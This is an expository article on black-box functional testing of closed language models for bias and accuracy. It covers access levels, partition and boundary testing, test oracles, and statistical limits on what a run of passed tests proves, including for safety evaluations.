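# Black-box functional testing of closed generative models for bias and accuracy

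## Closed models, functional tests, and what bias and accuracy mean

Black-box functional testing means checking a program by sending it inputs and comparing its outputs with a statement of what it should do, without looking inside it. Software engineers have tested ordinary programs this way for decades. Regulators, academics, journalists and business customers now do the same with generative AI models, usually to find out whether a model treats groups of people differently, or how often it is right.

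A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to an input, called the prompt. Most of the testing concerns large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A company offers a closed model only as a service. Customers type into a web page or send requests through an API (an interface for other programs), while the company keeps the weights, training data and internal computation private. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are offered this way. The makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek publish at least some of these details, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a general trend towards secrecy as competition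 grows.

### What a tester can reach

The terms for how much of a system a tester can see come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a term for information about how a company built and deployed the system. Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications and answer "approve" or "decline", and a tester suspects that the model treats women worse than men.

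A tester with black-box access can only choose inputs and observe outputs. This is enough to submit the same application twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, and compare the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the output tokens. The tester might then see that "approve" had a probability of 0.95 for the man and 0.60 for the woman, a difference that a black-box tester would miss if the model answered "approve" both times.

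White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers it computes from an input) and gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in those numbers), along with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). A tester could check whether the applicant's sex is recoverable from the activations. Similarly, Casper and colleagues suggest that if no classifier could tell from a model's internal representations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence than sample conversations that the model does not pander to the user's politics. Outside-the-box access is access to training data, documentation, internal test results and similar material. It might reveal that an unrepresentative group supplied the human judgements used in training, which would suggest where to look for bias.

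Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it under outside-the-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a company that runs someone else's model and holds its logs and system prompts but none of its internals. Readers therefore learn little from an audit's label unless the auditor also lists what they had access to.

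According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties in January 2026 often had only black-box access through an API, at the developer's discretion, and rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. Companies have some reason to withhold even token probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit is disputed.

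### A loan rule with three partitions

A functional test is one derived from a specification, a description of what the program should do. Anderson (2025) explains in *Functional testing*, a set of lecture slides, that "functional" refers to where the test comes from, not what it examines. The specification can be formal or quite loose. Because the tests do not depend on the code, they stay useful when the code changes but the required behaviour does not. ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, a syllabus for professional testers, makes this point about ordinary software, but it matters more for closed models because their providers can replace them at any time.

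Take a loan program with one written rule: accept applicants aged 18 to 65 and reject everyone else. Nobody needs to try every age. Equivalence partitioning divides the inputs into classes that the tester expects the program to treat alike, and here there are three: 0 to 17, 18 to 65, and 66 upwards. If one value in a partition exposes a defect, the reasoning in the ASTQB text goes, any other value in it should expose the same defect, so one test per partition is sufficient. Ages 10, 40 and 70 would do. (That expectation can fail, and testing theory has a good deal to say about when.)

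Now suppose the programmer wrote "older than 18" where the rule required "18 or older". The program still gives the right answer for 10, 40 and 70, but it turns away every 18-year-old. Boundary value analysis is meant to catch this kind of mistake by testing the values on either side of each edge between partitions, which here are 17, 18, 65 and 66. Hamburg and Roman (2025) set out the procedure step by step in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*. By their method, age 0 is also a boundary value because it is the lowest member of the lowest partition. The top partition has no highest member, so it contributes only 66. A stricter version also tests the neighbours of each boundary value, which here adds 1, 16, 19, 64 and 67.

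The extra tests catch errors that the two values at the edge miss. For a rule of the same form, a minimum length for login names, Hamburg and Roman went through the ten ways of writing the comparison with a wrong operator. Those two values exposed eight of them. In the loan program, one of the remaining two would be code that rejects an applicant as too young only if the age is exactly 17. That code gives the right answer at 17 and 18 and the wrong one at 16. It also fails at 0, which is a reason to test the outer edge too. All of this presupposes that the inputs have an order, since unordered inputs have no edge.

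Every test also needs an oracle to decide whether an output is right. The oracle can be a known answer, a rule, a person or another model. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a function $D$ that maps observed behaviour $a$ to true or false, and compare it with an ideal oracle $G$ that always gives the right answer. $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, meaning everything it accepts is right, and complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, meaning it accepts everything that is right. An unsound oracle can accept a wrong output, which Kaner calls a miss in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, and an incomplete one can reject a right output, which is a false alarm. For the loan program, the oracle is the rule. Anyone can compare an age with 18 and 65, and the comparison is both sound and complete.

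### The same question put to a language model

Suppose the bank replaces the program with a language model. It pastes each applicant's letter into the model, with an instruction to approve or decline the loan and write the applicant a short explanation. Standards bodies expect much of the older testing practice to carry over, and ISO/IEC (2025) published guidance on applying the general software-testing standards to AI systems. But several assumptions the tester could make about the loan program no longer hold.

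A written rule no longer settles each case. If the bank puts the age limits in its instructions, 17, 18, 65 and 66 remain sensible inputs. For everything else, the specification is something like "assess applications fairly". In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that requirements such as "unbiased" or "helpful" are hard to turn into exact checks. The usual reason for testing at the edges, that programmers tend to make mistakes there, is also weaker because no programmer wrote a comparison into the model.

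The input is now open text, so an applicant can write "17", "seventeen", a date of birth, or "I finish school this summer". Ages have an order, but names, dialects and tones of voice do not, so most of what varies between letters has no boundary values. Wording alone can also affect the output. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) cites evidence that subtle changes to a prompt can reverse a model's response. A tester who uses one letter to represent a whole partition is therefore testing both the partition and that letter's phrasing, and cannot tell from the result which one mattered.

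A language model's output can also vary because of random sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the service usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model approves application $x$. For the loan program, $p(x)$ was always 0 or 1. If $p(x)$ is 0.7 for some letter, two identical submissions receive different decisions with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. A tester who changes the name once and sees an approval turn into a refusal has therefore learned very little. The tester needs to submit both versions repeatedly to estimate the two probabilities and compare them.

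Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest token, reduces variation in outputs but doesn't eliminate it. Zheng and colleagues note that outputs can still vary with hardware and implementation. Providers also add variation. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists practical obstacles that include companies substituting weaker models or quantized ones (versions with less precise weights) without notice under heavy load, and updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results.

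The oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct, is affected most. Checking the word "approve" against a known answer is easy where one exists. The explanatory letter is harder to check because many different letters would be acceptable and there is no stored answer to match. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) states that for many systems, the only way to know whether an output is right is to do the work again, which here means having a loan officer read the file. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2020) named this difficulty the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

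Testers have substitutes, each with a drawback. People can read the outputs, but this is slow. Another model can read them instead. In *ASTRAL* (2025), a method for automated safety testing, a language model labels each output safe, unsafe or unknown and gives a reason. This is cheap, but the judging model has misses and false alarms of its own. Testers can also check a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. This doesn't require knowing whether any single output is right. Zheng and colleagues use the sentences "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". A sentiment classifier should give both the same label, and if it doesn't, at least one label is wrong. Likewise, changing only the name on a loan application should not change the decision. But passing these tests doesn't show that the outputs are correct,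 since a model that declines every application passes every name swap.

### What "biased" can mean

Someone who calls the bank's model biased may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim is that the decision shifts when a single attribute changes, so that $p(x)$ differs between two versions of an application that are identical except for, say, the applicant's sex. A tester checks this with a paired test, which submits both versions and compares the outputs. The result describes how the model responds to that attribute in that application.

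Another claim is that outcomes differ between groups. If the model approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the demographic parity gap is the difference between their selection rates, 15 percentage points. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, which gives $0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75$ for women. The two measures can give different impressions. If the model approved 4% of men and 3% of women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be only 1 percentage point.

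A shift and a gap can each occur without the other. A model that used only income would pass every paired test on sex but still produce a gap if the women in the pool earned less than the men. A model could also favour women by ten points in half of all applications and men by ten points in the other half. If the pools of men and women were similar, the gap would be about zero even though every application showed a shift.

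Both claims are descriptive. Calling a shift or a gap unfair is a normative judgement, which needs a standard from outside the test, such as a law, a policy or a moral argument. For example, the old loan rule treats a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old with identical finances in opposite ways, and it does the same to applicants of 65 and 66. The two measured shifts are equal, but most people would accept the lower limit, since minors generally cannot make binding loan contracts, and many would object to the upper one. Further testing of the program would not resolve that disagreement. Some critics use "bias" to mean that the model reasons in a prejudiced way. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

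### What "accurate" can mean

The narrowest claim about accuracy is that a model correctly answered a certain share of a fixed set of questions. The US standards agency NIST calls this benchmark accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the share the model would get right across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. An average also may not show how consistent the answers are. On two reasoning tasks where a set of models averaged roughly 83%, NIST found that results on any one question were more consistent for word problems about simple tables than for judgements of logical validity.

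Correctness in real use is a stronger claim than either. It concerns the operational distribution, the mix of inputs that the system receives in service, and the bank's applicants do not write like people who write test questions. A good set of functional tests may be an especially bad guide here, because the tests were chosen to find failures. Anderson compares failures to needles in a haystack, which can be found by searching where they are likely to be, but estimating how many there are requires sampling at random. Results in real use also depend on what people do with the outputs. NIST's ARIA programme accordingly treats field testing, with human users in realistic scenarios, as separate from testing the model, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Researchers at Princeton University made more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI,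 Google and Anthropic. They called their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks) do worse in deployment than on benchmarks.

Finally, a model can be accurate overall but inaccurate for some of its users. Suppose it answers 95% of questions correctly for fluent writers of English, who make up 90% of its users, and 60% for everyone else. Its accuracy in use is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60$, or 91.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of questions from each group, the same model would score 77.5%. A reader could not tell from either figure alone that one group gets wrong answers 40% of the time.

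## What testing theory says about partitions and boundaries

One test per partition is enough only if every other input in the partition would give the same verdict. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls a partition homogeneous if all its inputs succeed or all fail. The loan program that wrongly turned away 18-year-olds failed at one age in the 18-to-65 partition and worked at the other 47, so a test at 40 missed the fault.

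A tester can always redraw the partition after finding a failure so that the failing input has a class to itself. Hamlet and Taylor liken this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. To be useful, the right partition has to be drawn before anyone knows where the failures are, and they conclude that testers mostly can't do this.

### Why the perfect partition is no help

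Hamlet and Taylor start from the strictest meaning of "treated alike", under which two inputs belong together if they lead to the same output. A tester can group inputs by the program's output $P(x)$ and, separately, by the output $S(x)$ that the specification requires. Combining the two groupings gives classes whose members share both outputs. A loan program that only accepts or rejects has at most four such classes: correct acceptances, correct rejections, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

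All four are homogeneous, because within a class $P(x) = S(x)$ holds either for every input or for none. Therefore, if a tester tries any one input from each nonempty class, all the tests pass if and only if the program is correct. If the program is wrong on some input $x$, every input in the class containing $x$ fails, including the one tested.

Hamlet and Taylor call this partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". It seems to justify one test per class, but nobody can carry out the procedure. To pick an input from the class of wrong rejections, the tester must already know of an applicant whom the program wrongly rejects. Trying 40 and seeing an acceptance shows only that the class of correct acceptances has a member, and not finding a wrong rejection doesn't show that there are none. A tester who could show by other means that both classes of wrong answers were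 empty would have proved the program correct and would not need tests.

The partitions testers can draw in practice may therefore put inputs that pass and inputs that fail in the same class. The practical remedy is to sample each class more than once, which raises the question of what partitioning adds to plain sampling.

### Seeking failures and seeking confidence

The choice of test inputs depends on what the tests are for. Someone looking for failures should choose peculiar inputs, while someone who wants confidence in a program's daily performance has to imitate the operational distribution. Hamlet and Taylor expect the two kinds of test to have little in common. Suppose an auditor suspects that the bank's model mishandles applicants with income from three countries, and writes 50 test letters for such applicants. If the model mishandles 20, the auditor has found a real problem, but the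 40% failure rate doesn't estimate how often the model fails ordinary applicants. A random sample of 1,000 real letters would give that estimate, but it might include no applicants with income from three countries.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares debug testing and operational testing by how often the program fails in use after developers have fixed what the tests found. By this measure, a method that finds more failures can still leave a worse program if users rarely encounter those failures.

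Testers often treat the two purposes as one. They search hard for failures until they stop finding any, then conclude that the program is reliable. Hamlet and Taylor mainly object to that conclusion. By their calculation, passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about 1 time in 25. Choosing the classes cleverly doesn't make up for the small number of tests.

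### Partition tests against random tests

Random testing, which draws every test from the whole range of inputs, is the natural yardstick because it uses no partition. If a fraction $\theta$ of all inputs fail, $n$ random tests find at least one failure with probability

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1 - (1-\theta)^n.$$

Suppose instead that the tester divides the inputs into $k$ classes, that a fraction $\theta_i$ of class $i$ fails, and that the tester draws $n_i$ tests at random from it. Then

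$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}.$$

If one of 100 equal-sized classes always fails and the others never do, 1% of all inputs fail. One test in each class is certain to find a failure. A hundred random tests may all miss the failing class, so they find a failure with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Hamlet and Taylor show that, with one test per class and a random input equally likely to fall in any class, random testing never does worse relative to partition testing than about this. As the number of classes grows, the probability in this example approaches $1 - 1/e$.

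If the same failures are spread evenly, so that 1% of the inputs in every class fail, both formulas give 0.63, and drawing up the partition has no benefit in this case.

Partition testing can also do worse than random testing. Suppose one of two classes holds 90% of the inputs, and 10% of those fail, while no input in the other class fails. One test in each class finds a failure with probability 0.10. The overall failure rate is 9%, so two random tests find at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.91^2 \approx 0.17$. Partitioning does worse here because it puts half the tests in a class that holds a tenth of the inputs and none of the failures.

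These cases can be worked out by hand, but testers had trouble believing the general pattern. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated programs with 25 or 50 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of failing almost always, and otherwise failed less than 4.9% of the time. One test per class did only slightly better than the same number of random tests, even though classes this close to homogeneous ought to favour partitioning. With 25 classes, 32 random tests were as effective on average as one test per class, so random testing would be less work if drawing up the partition took more effort than running seven extra tests.

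Hamlet and Taylor found this counterintuitive and varied the settings. Making the classes more homogeneous hardly helped. Partition testing gained more when they made the failure-prone classes ones that random inputs seldom reach. In one such setting, partition tests found a failure with probability 0.71 and random tests with probability 0.48. They concluded that partitioning gains its advantage only by putting extra tests where failures are likely, and they proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program that have failed before, that the least experienced programmer wrote, or that a designer feels uneasy about.

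Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the classes are of equal size and receive equal numbers of tests. If the failures are also evenly divided among the classes, the two methods perform equally well. In the case where partition testing did worse, the classes were very unequal in size.

Later work removed the need for equal classes. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews a proof that allocating tests in proportion to class size guarantees a result at least as good as random testing, wherever the failures lie, and that no other allocation guarantees this. With ten tests in the 90/10 example, the proportional split is nine and one, which finds a failure with probability $1 - 0.9^9 \approx 0.613$. The probability is 0.611 for ten random tests and only 0.41 for five tests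 in each class. The gain over random testing can therefore be tiny. In one study the paper describes, a refined version of the strategy improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, raised a more basic objection. The earlier comparisons treated the failure rates as fixed and known, but a tester does not know them and should average over the possibilities. In the earlier example, the two classes hold 90% and 10% of the inputs. If the large class fails 10% of the time and the small class never fails, one test in each class finds a failure with probability 0.10, and two random tests find one with probability 0.17. If only the small class fails, at the same rate, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02. For a tester who considers both cases equally likely, the average probability is 0.100 for partition testing and 0.096 for random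 testing.

That lead is negligible, but it can grow with the number of classes. Gutjahr showed that if the unknown failure rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing can be up to $k$ times as likely as random testing to find a failure. For an extreme example, suppose each of ten classes has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise never fails, and one class holds nearly all the inputs. Ten random tests almost always land in that one class, so together they find a failure with probability about 0.01. One test in each class finds a failure with probability $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$.

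This seems the strongest argument for partitions in a bias audit, where the small classes may be speakers of a minority dialect or people with unusual family circumstances, whom a random sample of users would barely include. But it is still an argument about finding failures, and the size of the benefit depends on where the failures are. Frankl and colleagues observe that partition testing is much better in some scenarios one can construct, but that nobody knows how often such scenarios occur in practice.

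### Edges in the specification and edges in the behaviour

Boundary value analysis can be seen as a form of suspicion testing in which testers suspect the edges of partitions, and it has some experimental support. *An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing* (Reid, 1997) compared the three techniques on an operational avionics system of about 20,000 lines of code. For each technique, Reid considered every input value that would satisfy it and every value that would make a module fail, so the comparison did not depend on which tests happened to be chosen. Boundary value analysis was more effective than either equivalence partitioning or random testing.

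Testing at boundaries requires someone to find them first. Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, point out that no clear and objective method exists for identifying partitions or the boundaries between them. Most descriptions of boundary testing assume that the specification lists them, as the loan rule did, but an instruction such as "assess applications fairly" does not.

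Testers can instead look for boundaries in the program's behaviour. In *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) distinguish expected boundaries, which come from the specification or from analysis of it, from actual boundaries, where the running program's behaviour changes. Boundary value exploration searches for actual boundaries by comparing the outputs for neighbouring inputs. It needs no specification or oracle to find candidate boundaries, so an outsider with black-box access can use it.

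The search needs a measure of how sharply the output changes. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, modelled theirs on the derivative in calculus. For a program $P$ and two inputs $a$ and $b$, the version in the 2022 paper is

$$PDQ(a,b) = \frac{d_o(P(a), P(b))}{d_i(a,b)},$$

where $d_o$ is a distance between outputs and $d_i$ a distance between inputs. A high value means that the inputs are close together but the outputs are far apart. The 2022 paper works through a widely copied function that turns a number of bytes into readable text. It gives "99.9 kB" for 99,949 and "100.0 kB" for 99,950. If the output distance is just the difference in the length of the text, this pair scores 1. The pair 99,949 and 99,951 scores 0.5 because its inputs are twice as far apart, and 99,951 and 99,952 score 0 because both give "100.0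 kB". An automated search using this measure also found two neighbouring inputs, close to $10^{19}$, where the function went from printing "1000.0 EB" to crashing.

Actual boundaries can lie some way from the documented ones. The 2020 paper examined the date library of the programming language Julia, which reports a latest possible date in the year 252,522,163,911,149. The algorithm stepped forward from that date one day at a time and stopped when the difference between two neighbouring outputs was more than three standard deviations above the average so far. The library returned sensible dates for 280 days past the documented maximum, and on the next day it returned a negative year and a 16-digit month.

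### A sweep over every age

The same approach works on an invented case. Suppose the bank's language model follows the written age limits, so it always declines at 17 and 66. It approves a particular letter 95% of the time at ages 18 to 49 but only 80% of the time at ages 50 to 65, although the bank's instructions don't mention 50.

A tester submits the letter once at each of the ages 17, 18, 40, 65 and 66. The probability that all five answers match the rule is $0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \approx 0.72$, so the model will probably pass. The boundary values are too far from 50 to reveal the change there, and a single approval at 65 cannot show that approvals have become rarer.

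Another tester submits the letter 200 times at every age from 17 to 66, for a total of 10,000 submissions, and plots the approval rate. The plot has the two expected jumps at the written limits and an unexpected drop of about 15 percentage points between 49 and 50. Elsewhere, chance typically moves the rate by two to four points from one age to the next, so the drop stands out. With 20 submissions per age, the drop might not stand out, because chance would often produce 15-point differences between ages over 50. The tester could still compare averages over ranges of ages and then check a suspected drop with new submissions at 49 and 50.

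A tester who finds the step still has to decide whether it is a fault. If the loan runs for 15 years, a borrower of 50 will be 65 when it ends, and the bank might consider some extra caution reasonable, or it might consider it age discrimination. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, write that current algorithms reliably find candidate boundaries but still depend on people to interpret them. To see whether a language model could help, they had GPT-4.1 explain 20 boundary pairs and asked software professionals to rate the explanations. Of the ratings, 63.5% were favourable and 17% unfavourable. One explanation of a date boundary contained an invented claim, which lowered its ratings for correctness and usefulness.

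An exhaustive sweep is practical here because age is a single number with few values. Testing every age at each of 100 income levels would raise the total from 10,000 submissions to a million. Automated tools therefore sample widely and then search near each sample. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2025) used a search that favored varied boundaries as well as sharp ones, and it found candidates that the earlier method had missed.

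Researchers have also applied boundary testing to machine learning. In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and Bayley (2021) explored the inputs of trained classifiers to map the borders between the classes they had learned. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) guided a similar search using the probabilities that deep learning systems assign to their outputs. They called the method black-box, but a tester who sees only a closed model's final answers could not use it unmodified.

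### What carries over to a language model

Frankl and colleagues state an assumption common to most of this theory, that repeating an input always gives the same result. A language model that samples its answers violates this assumption, so a class is homogeneous only if all its letters pass every time or all fail every time, which is unlikely. The same-output classes in Hamlet and Taylor's theorem are not well defined for such a model, because an input no longer has a single output.

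The two probability formulas still hold if $\theta_i$ means the chance that a randomly chosen input from class $i$ fails on one submission. But the same $\theta_i$ can describe different behaviour. If $\theta_i$ is 0.5, half of the possible phrasings may always fail, or every phrasing may fail half the time. A tester who submits one randomly chosen phrasing ten times finds a failure with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.999 in the second. Ten randomly chosen phrasings, submitted once each, give 0.999 in both cases. Varying the wording is therefore better for finding failures than repeating it, although the tester still needs repeats to learn how one particular letter behaves.

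Boundary exploration needs similar changes. If the same letter produces two different replies, the output distance is positive and the input distance is zero, so the quotient is undefined. The age sweep avoided this by comparing approval rates. Distance between texts is a harder problem, because a sharp change in output between neighbouring texts may be what the bank wants. "I have now repaid the loan" and "I have not repaid the loan" differ by one letter, but a model should respond to them differently. Sweeps are most useful for attributes with a natural order, such as age, income or the length of a gap in employment.

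Testers of ordinary software also rely on failures being clustered. Chen and colleagues describe failing inputs that form blocks, strips or isolated points, and a method called adaptive random testing that exploits the clusters by choosing each new test far from the earlier ones. In a study of 12 programs, the method greatly reduced the number of tests needed for nine, by up to half. It made little difference for the other three, whose failures were isolated points. If small changes of wording can reverse a model's answer, some of its failures probably look like isolated points too, and spreading the tests out will not help much to find them.

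Random testing is the theoretical standard for confidence, but outside auditors often can't do it. It requires a sample from the operational distribution, which Chen and colleagues note may be unavailable even to a program's developers and can change during use. An auditor of a closed model usually has no access to customers' requests. Large-scale random testing also requires an automatic oracle, as Hamlet and Taylor point out, and there is rarely one for free-text answers. The auditor may therefore have to write test inputs by category. This is a practical reason to use partitions, but passing the resulting tests doesn't provide an estimate of the failure rate.

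Partitions are still useful for making sure that small groups and suspect topics get tested. Outsiders cannot know which engineer was inexperienced or which component caused concern, but they can learn from complaints, news reports and earlier audits where a model has failed before. If the output is judged soundly, one failure establishes that the model can fail on that kind of input. A pass is much weaker evidence, and its value can decline over time. Hamlet and Taylor note that once developers have corrected the faults a set of tests was designed to expose, there is no reason to give those tests further significance. The provider of a closed model can make such corrections unannounced after an audit is published, and a clean result on the same prompts would then be little evidence of how the model handles unpublished ones.

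## How much a set of passed tests proves

A single pass proves little, but a tester can sometimes calculate what many passes together rule out. Suppose the bank's model mishandles a fraction $p$ of the applications it receives, and a tester submits $n$ applications chosen at random from the same stream. Each passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Frankl and colleagues use the same expression to define reliability, the chance that a program handles a given number of uses without failing.

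If $(1-p)^n$ is very small, a clean result would be surprising from a model that failed that often. By convention, "very small" usually means 5%. To exclude a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the tester therefore needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.001$ the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 passes with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety tests of AI models and gets 299 passes for 1 in 100 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small, $n$ passes with no failures exclude failure rates above roughly $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who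 had not yet seen a particular complication and might be tempted to report its risk as zero.

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a service that answers a million queries a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The 2,995 passes are compatible with 900 failures a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about three million tests without a failure, equal to three days of the service's traffic, and someone or something would have to judge every answer.

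The 95% means that if the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a run of 2,995 tests would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The upper limit is also not an estimate of the rate. Twenty tests without a failure exclude only rates above 14%, and a buyer who put 14% into a cost calculation would rank that model below one that had failed 10 times in 100. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later, and they recommend stating prior knowledge openly and combining it with the data.

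Kaur calculates how far a test run with no failures should shift the odds between two specific failure rates. If 520 prompts all pass, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 towards a rate of 0.5% and away from 1%. (AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.) The same result shifts the odds towards 0.05% and away from 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Clean results are weaker evidence about rare failures because a short test would probably miss them anyway. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, all 520 prompts would pass 59% of the time.

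A tester who decides in advance to run about 4,740 tests can see one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher with 95% confidence. Restarting after each failure is invalid, however, because a model that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing any given batch of 2,995 tests, and therefore a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 batches.

### What the calculation assumes

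The tests have to come from the operational distribution. Frankl and colleagues define the failure rate as the total probability, in real use, of all the inputs on which the program fails. The same model can therefore have different failure rates for different customers. Kaur points out that passing every test on one mix of inputs places no limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester can justify a link between the two. For example, a model that mishandles only letters in Welsh will pass any number of tests in English.

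Public safety tests seem only weakly linked to real use. Kaur compared the wording of two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble what attackers send.

A well-worded test result states which mix of cases it covers. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into a formal engineering language. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, which the paper reports as a failure rate below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence, for cases from the mixture of prompts and models it evaluated. The paper adds that this result does not extend to arbitrary inputs.

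The tests also have to be independent, and prompts written from the same template are not. If a model handles one version of a letter well, it will probably handle nine rewordings well too. The standard correction divides the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 2,995 passes count as about 1,580 independent ones. Kaur describes this as an approximation, but correlation of this kind always makes a result with no failures more likely.

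The formula still holds when outputs are random if the tester submits a new application each time, but a claim about particular prompts requires running each one repeatedly. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that a single run disagreed with the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that another small model's estimated failure rate was near zero with few runs per prompt and settled at a higher level only with more runs. Even at temperature zero, that model failed about 5.5% of the time.

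A tester can apply the zero-failure formula to one prompt by submitting it repeatedly, but the result covers only that prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In the paper, a sample with no harmful answers gives an upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer but a lower limit of zero, so it can't distinguish a very unlikely answer from an impossible one. In the paper's example, a prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A result at one setting may not hold at another, and customers of a closed service don't always know which setting the provider uses.

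Frankl and colleagues also assume an oracle that detects every failure. If the oracle misses half of them, a model that fails 2 times in 1,000 appears to fail once, and 2,995 recorded passes rule out only true failure rates of 2 in 1,000 or more. If it never detects some type of failure, such as a polite letter that gives a false reason for the refusal, no number of passes can rule out that type. An oracle that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would raise about 30 false alarms in 2,995 tests of a perfect model, and someone would have to check each one.

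Finally, the results apply only to the system the tester queried. If the provider replaces the model, earlier passes are not evidence about the new one unless there is a separate reason to think the two behave alike.

### What operational testing offers

Operational tests sample inputs in proportion to how often users send them, so they provide both an estimate of the failure rate and an upper bound on it. Tests designed to find failures can't provide these.

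A tester who is good at guessing where faults lie can find more failures than one who samples from normal use, yet be less likely to make a program reliable enough. Frankl and colleagues imagine a program with six separate faults, one that affects 1% of uses and five that affect 0.1% each. The program fails 1.5% of the time, and its developers want to reduce that to 1% or less. They can run six tests and will fix every fault the tests expose. The fault-seeking tester aims one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for an operational tester, who draws all six tests at random from normal use. Yet the operational tester has a 5.8% chance of reaching the target and the fault-seeking tester only 4.1%, because reaching it requires fixing the large fault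 or all five small ones.

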